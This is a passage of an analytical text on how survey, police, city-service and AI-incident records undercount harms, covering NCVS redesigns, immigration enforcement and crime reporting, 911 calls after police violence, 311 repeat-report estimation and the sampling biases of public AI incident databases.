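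The second stage could easily miss some victims. A person who froze, or who was too drunk to consent, might not say that anyone had attacked them. The incident report also had no question about psychological coercion or being unable to consent.

*Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (Truman and Brotsos, 2022) describes the main changes. Interviewers now read shorter sets of examples and get a yes or no to each, instead of reading a long list and waiting for a response. The new version has more prompts about rape and sexual assault, which describe specific acts, and it explains what sexual contact means. A respondent no longer has to think of an event as rape to mention it, which removes some of the need for the "naming" that Felstiner and colleagues saw as the first step towards a claim.

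The shorter prompts probably also explain much of the increase in simple assault, because minor attacks are easy to overlook in a long list. A third possible cause is that the new questionnaire makes incidents easier to classify. In a field test from October 2019 to March 2020, the version that BJS later adopted gave interviewers more of the details needed to decide whether an incident was a crime and of what type. Some of the extra crimes in 2024 may therefore be incidents that people had always mentioned but BJS could not classify. In the field test, the new version also produced higher rates of both violent and property crime than the old one.

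The BJS survey at first counted rape but no other sexual assaults, which it added later, according to Fisher and Gross (2025) in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Rape and Sexual Assault*. The 1992 redesign added prompts to help people recall incidents and improved the questions on rape and domestic violence, according to Truman and Morgan (2025) in *The Future of the NCVS*.

A higher count is not always more accurate. In 2014 and 2015, the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) and the research company Westat tried another set of questions on about 5,800 women aged 18 to 49 in five metropolitan areas. BJS later called the method problematic because it produced "extremely high rates" of rape and sexual assault, far above the FBI's figures. But the FBI counts only rapes that the police know about, so a large gap is to be expected if most victims don't tell the police. A fairer test would compare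 the police figures with the number of victims who say the police knew.

The reporting rate also depends on the questionnaire. With the old questions, the police knew of about 24% of 560,890 rapes and sexual assaults, or about 132,000. The new questions raised the total to 910,530. If the police knew of none of the additional cases, the reporting rate would fall to about 15% (132,000 / 910,530). If victims reported the additional cases as often as the others, it would stay at 24%. Under-reporting can therefore look worse simply because a survey has become better at finding victims.

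### The preliminary figures for 2025

BJS has used only the new questionnaire since January 2025, and its estimates for that year are preliminary. Truman and Tapp warn against comparing them with estimates for years before 2024, which come from the old questionnaire. For example, the new questionnaire gave a rate of 104.6 thefts other than burglary and car theft per 1,000 households in 2024 and 85.2 in 2025, a fall of 19%. Comparing the 2025 rate with the old questionnaire's 83.1 for 2023 would instead show a small rise.

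CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports a 25% fall, which applies only to violent crime excluding simple assault. The rate for all violent crime fell by about 10%, from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000 people, a difference that could be due to chance. Interviewers did no work in October and November 2025 because government funding had lapsed, so BJS gave the other four months of the half-year 50% more weight.

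### Whom the survey misses

The survey excludes children under 12, people in prisons and hospitals, and people living on military bases. Lohr also lists nursing home residents, homeless people and visitors to the country as excluded. The survey does include people living in college dormitories and rooming houses. Some excluded groups, such as prisoners and homeless people, may face an unusually high risk of violence and may also find it hard to report a crime.

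Many people in the sample do not answer. In 2024, 60% of eligible households took part and 81% of eligible people in those households gave an interview, so about 49% of the people selected took part. That share was close to 90% in 1993. The 2025 rates, 53% of households and 78% of people within them, imply that it fell to about 41%.

Response rates in 2024 were lower for men, Hispanic people and those aged 12 to 24, according to Lohr. Only about 40% of people aged 18 to 24 responded, and this age group usually has the highest rate of victimization. BJS gives extra weight to the young people who answer, so that their age group is represented in proportion to its size. This works only if those who answer are victimized at about the same rate as those who do not. If the 40% who answer suffered 30 crimes per 1,000 people and the other 60% suffered 60, the true rate for the age group would be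 48 per 1,000, but the survey's estimate would be 30, however much weight BJS gave the young.

People who take part in the survey may also leave out crimes. Lohr gives the example of a domestic violence victim who does not tell the interviewer. Interviews take place at home or by telephone, so the offender may be in the room. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential, but this only helps if respondents believe it. Noncitizens reported 13.4 violent victimizations per 1,000 people in 2024, compared with 24.0 for citizens. They may suffer less violence, or they may tell a government interviewer less, perhaps because they fear immigration enforcement. The survey cannot show which is true, because it is the record used to judge police figures.

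Language barriers could hide victims in the same way. Tapp and Coen do not say which languages interviewers use in their description of the method, and Lohr gives response rates by Hispanic origin but not by language. If a relative has to interpret, victims may be unwilling to describe an assault, especially one the relative committed. If nobody can interpret, the person probably becomes a nonrespondent.

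Small groups can disappear from the results even when their members answer the survey. Tapp and Coen combine American Indians, Alaska Natives and people of two or more races because too few were interviewed to show each group separately. This combined group had the highest rate of violent victimization in 2024, at 90.2 per 1,000 people, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 37 to 143.

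## Fear, distrust and reports to the police

If people who distrust the police report fewer crimes, distrust may not be the reason. They may also suffer different crimes, or live where officers are slow to respond. People's opinions of the police are also a poor guide to whether they will report a crime. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, cite a survey in which 93% of Black and 90% of White respondents said they would call the police about a burglary, but only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of White respondents.

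Raval's test of whether distrust helps explain the gap in fraud complaints had a similar problem, since it relied on opinion surveys and on ruling out other explanations. A better test needs an event that frightens one group in some places before others, and crime records that don't come from the police.

### Secure Communities

In 2008 the US government began Secure Communities, a program that checked people booked into local jails against immigration records. The jails already sent these people's fingerprints to the FBI, and the program passed the fingerprints on to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department found grounds for deportation, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could ask the jail to hold the person until ICE agents arrived. Local officials could refuse to hold someone, but they could not stop the department from getting the fingerprints.

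The program targeted people under arrest, not victims, but many immigrants believed that local police were now acting as immigration agents. About 20% of the people jails transferred to ICE had no criminal charge or conviction. In a 2012 survey, 44% of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because officers might ask about their immigration status or that of people they knew. The share was 70% among unauthorized immigrants and 28% among U.S.-born Latinos.

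Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, measured the program's effect on victims. Counties joined at different times between October 2008 and January 2013 because the government lacked the technology and resources to start everywhere at once. Counties with more Hispanic residents and those near the Mexican border tended to join early. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, a county's crime rate and economy did not predict when it joined.

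The researchers measured how Hispanic people's experience changed in counties that had joined, and subtracted the change over the same period in counties still waiting to join. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed in both sets of counties, such as a national recession. It assumes that the two sets would have followed the same trend without the program, and their trends were similar in the two years before it began.

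The data came from the National Crime Victimization Survey. The table shows the results for Hispanic respondents in the two years after a county joined. The intervals come from the standard errors in the paper.

| Hispanic respondents | Before the program | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a victim in a given month | 0.90% | +0.15 points (0.02 to 0.28) |
| Share of crimes that victims reported to the police | 33.0% | −9.4 points (−16.6 to −2.3) |
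| Chance of being a victim and reporting it | 0.31% | −0.005 points (−0.07 to +0.06) |

Gonçalves and colleagues estimate that victimization of Hispanic people rose by 16%, which would mean about 1.3 million extra crimes against them over two years if the effect was the same nationwide. The fall in reporting was mainly in property crime, where Hispanic victims' reporting dropped by 34%. Their reporting of violent crime did not fall significantly. Reporting and victimization among non-Hispanic people did not change significantly.

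The intervals are wide, but when counties are grouped by the month they joined, reporting fell in 30 of the 31 groups. The fall may not have lasted. In the raw data charted in NBER's *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics* (2024), Hispanic reporting fell below 25% within three quarters and was back near 30% after eight.

Fear could also have changed who answered the survey. The researchers found no significant fall in response rates, even in heavily Hispanic neighborhoods. If every household lost from the survey had been Hispanic and had suffered no crime, that would explain at most 26% of the rise in victimization. The share of respondents who called themselves Hispanic fell by 3%, which could explain at most another 20%. If frightened people hid crimes from the interviewers, the true rise would be larger than the estimate.

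This survey has had a Spanish questionnaire since 2004, according to the appendix by Gonçalves and colleagues, so language is less of a problem, at least for Spanish speakers.

Crime reporting also seems to rise when policy becomes friendlier to immigrants. Gonçalves and colleagues cite two studies in which Hispanic people reported 9% and 4% more crime after such reforms.

### Why the number of reported crimes looked flat

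Before the program, about 0.90% of Hispanic people suffered a crime in a given month and 33.0% of those victims reported it, so about 0.30% of Hispanic people did both. The estimated changes imply that afterwards about 1.05% suffered a crime and 23.6% of those victims reported it, or about 0.25% of Hispanic people, a fall of 17%. The rounded estimates, a 16% rise in victimization and a 30% fall in reporting, give a similar fall of 19%.

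The two effects therefore do not cancel out, because a 16% rise in crime would offset a fall in reporting from 33% to about 28%, but not a fall to below 24%. Yet when the researchers estimated reported crime directly, they found a fall of less than 2%.

The mismatch probably arises mainly from imprecision. The interval for reported crime in the table runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%, so it is consistent with both a flat count and a 17% fall. The researchers describe the result as a precise null, which seems too strong for Hispanic victims. A smaller fall in reporting, of 4 or 5 points, would also fit the data and have kept the count level.

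The change would be even harder to see in police records, which usually leave out the victim's ethnicity. Hispanic people made up about 15% of the population, so a 17% fall in the crimes they reported would lower the total by only about 2.5%. Earlier studies of Secure Communities relied on police records and found no meaningful effect on crime. Anyone reading those records would have concluded that the program had not affected Hispanic people's safety, even though they were suffering more crime and reporting less of it.

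### How less reporting can lead to more crime

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the fall in reporting caused most of the rise in crime. In their model, a person commits a crime if

M > c + r × a × (x + pD)

M is what the offender gains, c is the cost to the offender apart from punishment, r is the chance that the victim reports the crime, and a is the chance that the police then catch the offender. The ordinary punishment is x, the chance that the police refer the offender to immigration officials is p, and the cost of deportation is D.

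Secure Communities made deportation after an arrest more likely, which should deter offenders who could be deported. But victims also feared deportation, for themselves or for people they knew, so they reported fewer crimes. Offenders who are citizens cannot be deported, so the program only reduced their chance of punishment.

Arrest records give some support to this account. In heavily Hispanic neighborhoods, the Hispanic share of people arrested fell 1.5 percentage points from 54%. If the program had raised crime by putting immigrants out of work, that share should have risen. However, the share would also fall if victims became especially reluctant to report Hispanic offenders, such as relatives they did not want ICE to deport. To estimate from the arrests who the new offenders were, the researchers assume that this did not happen.

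The groups of counties where reporting fell most also tended to have the largest rises in crime. The researchers then used estimates from earlier studies to predict how much crime the program's other effects would cause. Changes in employment, wages, family structure and the immigrant population would together raise monthly victimization by only about 0.03 points, compared with 0.28 points for the fall in reporting. The actual rise was smaller than predicted, at 0.15 points, and the researchers suggest that deterrence may explain the difference.

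The police response is the weakest part of this explanation. Only 4.4% of crimes against Hispanic victims led to an arrest before the program. That share fell by 1.6 percentage points under it, which could be due to chance. Offenders would have to notice a small change in an already small risk, or know that Hispanic victims had become less likely to call the police.

The 2024 paper estimated that a 10% fall in the reporting rate raises crime by 5% to 6%. The new version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), puts the increase at 7.9%. If that is right, the police would receive 97% as many reports as before (0.90 × 1.079). Recorded crime would fall by 3%, which looks like a slight improvement, while actual crime rose by almost 8%.

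Secure Communities may also have reduced other kinds of reporting. EconoFact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025), a summary by the same three economists, cites research linking the program to fewer safety complaints to government regulators and more injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers. Cordova, Evans and colleagues (2026) found that the authorities identified more Hispanic children as victims of maltreatment after the program began, and confirmed a larger share of the allegations about them. This could mean that maltreatment rose while people stopped reporting the less certain cases.

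### Immigrants who report more often

Another analysis of the same survey seems to contradict these findings. *Immigrants Cut Victimization Rates, Boost Crime Reporting* (Bier and Salazar, 2025), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used answers from 2017 to 2023, the years for which the survey recorded citizenship. It found that violent crimes against immigrants were more likely to reach the police than those against people born in the United States. The reverse was true for property crimes.

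| Share of crimes reported to the police | US-born | All immigrants | Noncitizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Property crime | 33% | 31% | 29% |

The differences for violent crime and the lower figure for property crimes against noncitizens are statistically significant. Immigrants were also more likely to report a violent crime themselves instead of leaving it to someone else (34% compared with 26%).

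The mix of violent crimes that immigrants suffer explains little of the gap. If immigrants had reported each kind of crime as often as US-born victims did, their overall rate would have been about 43.5%, barely above the US-born rate. Robbery accounts for about half of the gap. Immigrant victims reported 71% of robberies, and US-born victims reported 51%. Nearly four in five immigrant robbery victims did not know the robber. People may find it easier to report a stranger than a relative, though Bier and Salazar do not test this.

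The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Bier and Salazar compare immigrants with other people, while Gonçalves and colleagues measure how reporting by Hispanic people changed when enforcement increased. Suppose immigrants would report 55% of violent crimes if they had no fear of deportation, and fear lowers the figure to 49%. Their reporting rate would still be higher than the 42% rate among US-born victims.

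The groups and crimes also differ. Bier and Salazar's immigrants come from every part of the world, and many are citizens, while the Secure Communities study covers Hispanic people, including those born in the United States. In that study, reporting fell mainly for property crime, which noncitizens also report less in Bier and Salazar's data. Someone whose bicycle was stolen has less to gain from calling the police than someone facing a robber, so even a small fear of deportation may stop the bicycle's owner from calling.

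Unauthorized immigrants make up almost half of noncitizens, but the survey does not identify them. If the most frightened people avoid government interviewers as well as the police, the survey will overstate how often immigrants report crime. Bier and Salazar cite research finding that Spanish speakers were as likely as native English speakers to respond to the survey from 2011 to 2014, but Asian people who did not speak English were somewhat less likely to respond.

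Bier and Salazar accept that immigrants might report even more if they faced less risk of deportation, and note that their results predate the mass deportations of 2025. Immigrants' reporting rate for violent crime had already fallen from 51% in 2017–2019 to 47% in 2020–2023, perhaps because more of them had arrived recently.

### Police violence and 911 calls

Victims may also avoid the police because they have heard about police violence. In October 2004, a group of mostly off-duty Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, and left him lying in the street. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* made the beating public on February 6, 2005, in a story with a photograph of his face.

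Desmond and colleagues counted weekly 911 calls about crime in 596 small areas of the city from March 2004 to December 2005. They used the trend before the story to predict how many calls people would have made without it, adjusting for the time of year and recorded crime. In their 2016 paper, they estimated that the story led to about 22,200 fewer calls over more than a year, with more than half of the drop in Black neighborhoods. Calls from Black neighborhoods did not change in the weeks between the beating and the newspaper's report, which suggests that the publicity mattered.

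There were also 32% more murders from March to August 2005 than in the same months of 2004 and 2006, according to the American Sociological Association's summary, *Police Violence Against Unarmed Black Men Results in Loss of Thousands of Crime-Related 911 Calls*. A rise in one city over six months could have many causes.

In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), Zoorob challenged the main result of Desmond and colleagues. They had fitted a curve to the calls after the story, and one unusual point at the end can greatly change the shape of such a curve. Zoorob found such a point in the final week of data, 47 weeks after the story. Without it, the same analysis showed no significant effect on calls. Methods that relied on the weeks close to the story also found no decline in Black neighborhoods, White neighborhoods or the city as a whole.

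Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* with a new analysis that dropped the unusual week and controlled for temperature. The newspaper had published the story in February, when crime is at its lowest. Recorded crime then rose with the warmer weather while calls stayed roughly flat, so Desmond and his colleagues argued that people were making fewer calls per crime. In the new analysis, calls fell below the expected level and returned to it within a few months.

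The new results show an effect lasting a few months, which is much weaker than the original effect of more than a year, although Desmond and colleagues called the two highly consistent. The data end less than a year after the story, so the original duration seems to have come from extending the curve past the last observation. The shorter dip is plausible, but it depends on a temperature control that Desmond and colleagues added after Zoorob's criticism. Neither the estimate of 22,200 lost calls nor the link to murders is reliable.

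The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had an independent record of crime in Milwaukee. Recorded crime depends partly on how often people call the police. If they call less, recorded crime also falls, and part of the drop in calls then looks like a real fall in crime.

In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025) compared 911 calls with gunshots, which sensors can detect whether or not anyone calls the police. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, gunshots rose sharply in 13 large US cities while 911 calls fell. The pattern appeared in both White and non-White neighborhoods and outlasted the protests. National survey data also showed that victims became less likely to report crimes because they feared police harassment.

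Ang and colleagues propose the ratio of calls to gunshots as a measure of attitudes towards the police. But the ratio can fall without any loss of trust, for example if gunfire rises because more people carry guns and calls about other problems stay level. The pandemic also changed daily life in 2020, including which crimes people suffered and witnessed.

A critic writing in City Journal, the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine, argues that the study may have detected a drop in policing rather than in trust. If officers made fewer stops and patrols, gunfire could have risen without any change in the public's attitudes. Ang and colleagues found no large declines in police response times, but officers can answer calls promptly and still patrol less. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) tested this explanation more directly in a study of police shootings. Gun violence rose on the blocks near a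 police shooting, but traffic stops, patrols and arrests there did not fall compared with other blocks.

The evidence that police violence affects reporting is weaker than the evidence on Secure Communities. News of George Floyd's murder reached every city at about the same time, so none could serve as a comparison. The strongest part of the 2025 study is probably the survey, because it records whether victims reported a crime and, if not, why.

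### Fear of enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Immigration enforcement increased sharply in 2025, and Bier and Salazar describe changes that could discourage victims from calling the police. In January, the acting director of ICE told agents they did not have to look for signs that a person was a crime victim, or count those signs in the person's favor. Some immigrants who came to the attention of local police that year ended up in ICE custody.

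Most of the direct evidence measures fear rather than reporting. In April 2025, before the largest increase in enforcement, about 41% of immigrants feared that ICE would detain or deport them or a family member. In a small 2025 survey of lawyers and advocates for immigrant survivors of domestic abuse, 76% said that their clients were worried about calling the police. The 76% is a share of respondents, not of victims, and a lawyer with one frightened client could have given the same answer as a lawyer with fifty. The survey also misses victims who were too afraid to ask an advocate for help.

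Bier and Salazar thought it was too soon to say whether immigrants' reporting would fall. The crime survey should eventually help answer that. But it has a new questionnaire, so analysts can compare 2025 with only half of the 2024 sample, which leaves few immigrant victims to study.

Refusals may also matter more this time, because the share of households taking part in the survey has fallen from about 77% during Secure Communities to 53% in 2025. If frightened families are now among those who refuse, both the police and the survey will miss the crimes they suffer.

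## City service requests: estimating the gap without a list of victims

A robbery victim can describe the crime to a survey interviewer months later, but few people could list every broken streetlight they had walked past in that time, and such problems often have no particular victim. Nobody has a full list of these problems, or of AI failures. In many North American cities, people report broken streetlights and fallen trees through 311, a non-emergency number that usually also has a website and an app. New York's 311 takes more than 500 types of request, according to NYC311's *About NYC 311*, and receives over 3 million reports a year.

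The number of contacts a city receives can change even when conditions on its streets do not. Inquiries to New York's 311 fell by 34% in the first four months of the 2026 fiscal year. A City of New York performance report attributes the drop mainly to a new online portal, which had sent the hotline a burst of automated inquiries in the earlier period.

### What repeat reports reveal

Counts alone cannot separate how often trees fall from how often people report them, so Liu and colleagues use duplicate reports of the same fallen tree, which many cities already link together. The first report establishes that the tree is down, and the researchers can then count how often people report it again. If repeat reports come quickly in one area, the first report probably came quickly too. Statisticians use a similar idea to estimate how many species a survey has missed from how often it found the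 same species twice.

The model assumes that people report an open problem at random moments, at a constant average rate of r reports per day. This r is the λ of the earlier formula. Two results follow:

average delay before the first report = 1 / r

chance of a report within T days = 1 − e^(−rT)

The researchers estimate r by dividing the number of repeat reports by the number of problem-days, the total time that the problems stayed open after their first reports. Suppose five trees in District A each lie in the street for six days after the first report, and the city receives three repeat reports about them. District B also produces three repeat reports, but over 100 problem-days.

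| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat reports | 3 | 3 |
| Problem-days | 30 | 100 |
| Reports per day (r) | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Average delay before the first report | 10 days | 33 days |
| Chance of a report within two weeks | 75% | 34% |

If 100 trees fall in each district and neighbors clear any unreported tree after two weeks, the city will record 75 trees in District A and 34 in District B. Dividing each count by the chance that a tree is reported gives 100 for both districts. From the counts alone, District A would seem to have had more than twice as many fallen trees.

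Three repeats are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% interval for District A's r is about 0.02 to 0.29, which includes District B's figure, so the method needs thousands of problems.

The estimate also depends on when the researchers stop counting. If they stopped just before the second report, they would find no repeats. If they stopped at the last report, they would leave out the days without reports that followed. In a simulation with a true rate of 2 reports per day, stopping there gave an estimate of about 9. Liu and colleagues instead stopped at the city's inspection, its work order or 100 days, whichever came first. They proved that this method is valid even if the city inspects a tree sooner when more people report it.

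### Trees in New York, potholes in Chicago

The New York data cover 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. Parks department staff link repeat reports only when they inspect a tree, so the researchers left out the 37% of requests that led to no inspection. They also used anonymized contact details to remove repeat calls by the same person. That left 81,638 separate problems. The estimates below adjust for the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, and the inspector's risk score.

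| Average delay before the first report | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree with the highest risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sidewalk or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

A simple count of repeat reports would have suggested the opposite, because people in Manhattan had less time to send them. Inspectors usually reached a Manhattan tree in about two days and a Queens tree in five or six. Manhattan averaged 1.12 reports per problem and Queens 1.31.

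The direction of the borough gap is more certain than its size, which depends on how the model treats problems with no repeat reports. The main version sets aside an estimated 66% of problems as ones that could never get a second report, perhaps because an official had already tagged the tree. Liu and colleagues also ran a plain version that doesn't do this, and describe its results as similar. The differences between types of problem are similar, but the plain version's coefficients imply a delay of about 12 days for the most hazardous trees in both Manhattan and Queens. With public data for 2015 to 2022, which still include repeat calls by the same person, the main version estimates that reporting is more than three times as fast in Manhattan as in Queens.

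Tropical Storm Isaias made it possible to check the predicted delays against real ones. It hit New York around noon on August 4, 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, up from about 200 on a normal day. Because the storm had probably brought down most of the reported trees, the researchers could measure the delay from the storm to each first report. They sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays matched closely (a correlation of 0.88). For individual problems, the correlation was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing large groups of problems, but not for predicting when someone will report a particular tree. The check covers only trees reported within ten days.

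The researchers also estimated reporting speed for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. People in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems about three times as fast as people in Queens. The next table shows how reporting speed changes when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between an average area and one in the top sixth. Each characteristic is considered separately. The Chicago figures come from a similar analysis of 949,352 requests about streets, lights and water from 2019 to 2022.

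| Characteristic of the area | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
| Median house value | +7% | −5% |
| White residents | +6% | no change |
| Income per person | +5% | −5% |
| College graduates | +4% | −5% |
| Hispanic residents | +3% | +7% |
| Black residents | −4% | −2% |

Reports came faster from richer and better-educated areas in New York but slightly slower from such areas in Chicago. In both cities, reports came a little faster from areas with more Hispanic residents, whereas heavily Hispanic areas filed fewer fraud complaints per victim. Commuters and visitors can also report a fallen tree, so a busy area may have fast reports even if its own residents seldom call. The model leaves out language, so it does not show whether people with limited English report more slowly.

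Each characteristic changes the speed by less than 10%, but the speed differs threefold between neighborhoods. Much of that gap must come from something else, or from several characteristics acting together.

Slow reporting adds to the time people live with a danger. The city dealt with the highest-risk tree problems within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens, counting from the estimated start of each problem. Part of that difference arose after the first report, because inspectors and crews also took longer in Queens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the city could rank problems by when they probably started instead of when someone reported them, and send inspectors to slow-reporting areas without waiting for a report. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024), a follow-up done with the parks department, compares the city's past response-time targets with calculated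 alternatives.

### What the method takes for granted

The city has to recognize when two reports describe the same problem. This is fairly easy for a tree at a known address and much harder when people describe a problem in different words or give no location. New York links reports only after an inspection, so if inspectors favor trees with many reports, the linked data will make everyone look quicker to report than they are. Chicago links repeats whether or not anyone has inspected the problem.

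The method also assumes that an earlier report doesn't discourage later ones. Someone who sees a tag on a tree, or finds the problem already listed in an app, may not bother to report it. Areas can still be compared if this happens equally everywhere. But if half the people in one neighborhood checked the app first and stayed silent when they found the tree listed, that neighborhood's r would halve, even though its first reports came in as fast as before.

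The method also requires that people report independently of one another. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment, because the neighbors who might report them are likely to talk to each other.

Problems that no one reports contribute nothing to the estimate, and the method assumes that they resemble reported problems of the same type in the same area. Suppose 100 trees fall in a district, half on busy streets where r is 0.2 and half on quiet streets where r is 0.01, and each lies there for two weeks. The city would hear about roughly 47 of the trees on busy streets and 7 of those on quiet ones. Nearly all the repeat reports would be about trees on busy streets, so an analyst who grouped all the streets together would estimate r at about 0.18 and the total at 58 trees. That estimate would miss 42 trees, almost all of them on quiet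 streets.

Even a correct r gives only the speed of reporting. To turn it into a reporting rate, an analyst must also know how long unreported problems last, which the city does not record.

### Checking reports against buildings, neighbors and inspections

Other researchers have looked for outside evidence of problems. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) studied apartments without heat or hot water in New York. They used each building's physical condition to predict how likely it was to have a heating violation, then compared the prediction with its tenants' complaints. However, city inspectors mostly visit a building after someone complains, so a model trained on the violations they find may miss problems in buildings where tenants don't complain.

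In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer examines two kinds of under-reporting of heating problems. In some buildings nobody calls, and Boxer uses the buildings' structure and the neighborhood's characteristics to estimate how many of them had a problem. In others, tenants call, but they make fewer calls per apartment per day than tenants in buildings of similar size with problems of similar length. The two analyses largely agreed on which neighborhoods under-report. The second probably misses some cases, because Boxer estimates a problem's length from the dates of the calls, and a long problem with few calls can look short.

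Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used reports from neighboring areas to infer unreported floods. If a tract has no reports after a storm but flooding is reported in every tract around it, it probably flooded too. In their model of Hurricane Ida in 2021, each adjacent tract that flooded instead of staying dry multiplied a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8. Across three storms, they estimated that White residents' reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents', 18% higher than Hispanic residents' and 12% higher than Asian residents'.

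Nobody knew which tracts had flooded, so the researchers tested the model by using reports from about the first four hours after Ida to predict later ones. It did this better than simpler methods that ignored under-reporting. But a version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere ranked the tracts just as well, with slightly larger errors, so the test gives little support to the 24% figure. Later reports also come from the same residents, so they cannot reveal a flood in a place where people never call. Neighboring tracts often have similar residents, so a whole cluster that seldom reports could look dry.

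Routine inspections are better evidence because they happen whether or not anyone complains. New York, for example, rates the condition of each street about once a year. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million reports from 2021 to 2023 with about 1 million inspections of streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. They tried to exclude inspections prompted by reports. For rodents, where the data don't give the reason for a visit, they kept only inspections that covered many buildings in the same tract in the same week.

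Where inspectors had found the same conditions, people were more likely to report a problem in areas that were denser, richer or better educated, or had more White residents. This finding agrees with Liu and colleagues' New York results and does not depend on repeat reports.

Reports alone poorly predicted what inspectors found. A model that used only reports had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.53 for one that used both reports and inspections. Most of the improvement came from the inspections. Reports helped noticeably only for rodents, and only when the model was trained on few inspections. This benefit may not hold elsewhere, since earlier research in Washington, D.C., found that rodent reports did not accurately predict inspection results.

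The inspections cover only 5 of the 139 types of problem in the data. For the other 134, the model applies the average reporting behavior for those five. That average could be far off for any one type. In the tree data, for example, people reported hazards about 20 times as fast as root damage.

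## Public databases of AI incidents

Most entries in public databases of AI incidents start as news stories. The person harmed seldom files a report, so the proxy reporter is usually a journalist, and harms that no journalist covers rarely appear. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) names three databases that researchers commonly cite: the AI Incident Database (AIID); the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries; and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository.

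The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020, and its founders modelled it on aviation safety databases. But aviation has specialist teams who investigate accidents, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights*. The AIID has no investigators, so its editors rely on what the press and other public sources have published.

### Where the entries come from

Anyone can suggest an incident to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. Most suggestions are news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. By 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors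 pass on articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters send a single report and that the most prolific are current or former AIID editors. The eight news outlets that supplied the most reports, led by *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*, are all British or American and publish mainly in English. They supplied 632 reports, roughly a fifth of the total at the time, and the rest came from about 1,200 websites.

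AIAAIC works much like the AIID. The OECD's monitor is automated and did not take public suggestions when Agarwal and Nene reviewed it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it detects events from "reputable international news outlets". A commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then sorts the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, which inflates the count.

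| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the events | Contributors and editors | Software that reads the news | Contributors |
| Who decides what to include | Editors | A language model | Reviewers |
| What qualifies | An alleged harm or near harm that involves AI | An event in which AI leads to harm (incident) or plausibly could (hazard) | A sudden event that becomes public and causes disruption, loss, an emergency or a crisis |
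| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) |

AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public, so it excludes private harms, however serious. The OECD also treats its data as a record of media coverage. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how attention shifts between 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

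### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it becomes an entry. The table gives an example of a harm that each filter would stop.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | A model gives people in certain postcodes lower credit scores, and nobody compares the scores |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes it as a failure of AI | A rejected applicant never learns that software ranked the applications |
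| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | The company deletes its logs |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A professional hides the use of a chatbot that made the mistake |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the case in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The harm builds up over years without any single event |

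As in the earlier chain from harm to report, small differences between groups multiply at each filter. The harms most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and they happen to well-resourced, English-speaking people who complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. They contrast this with an imagined credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

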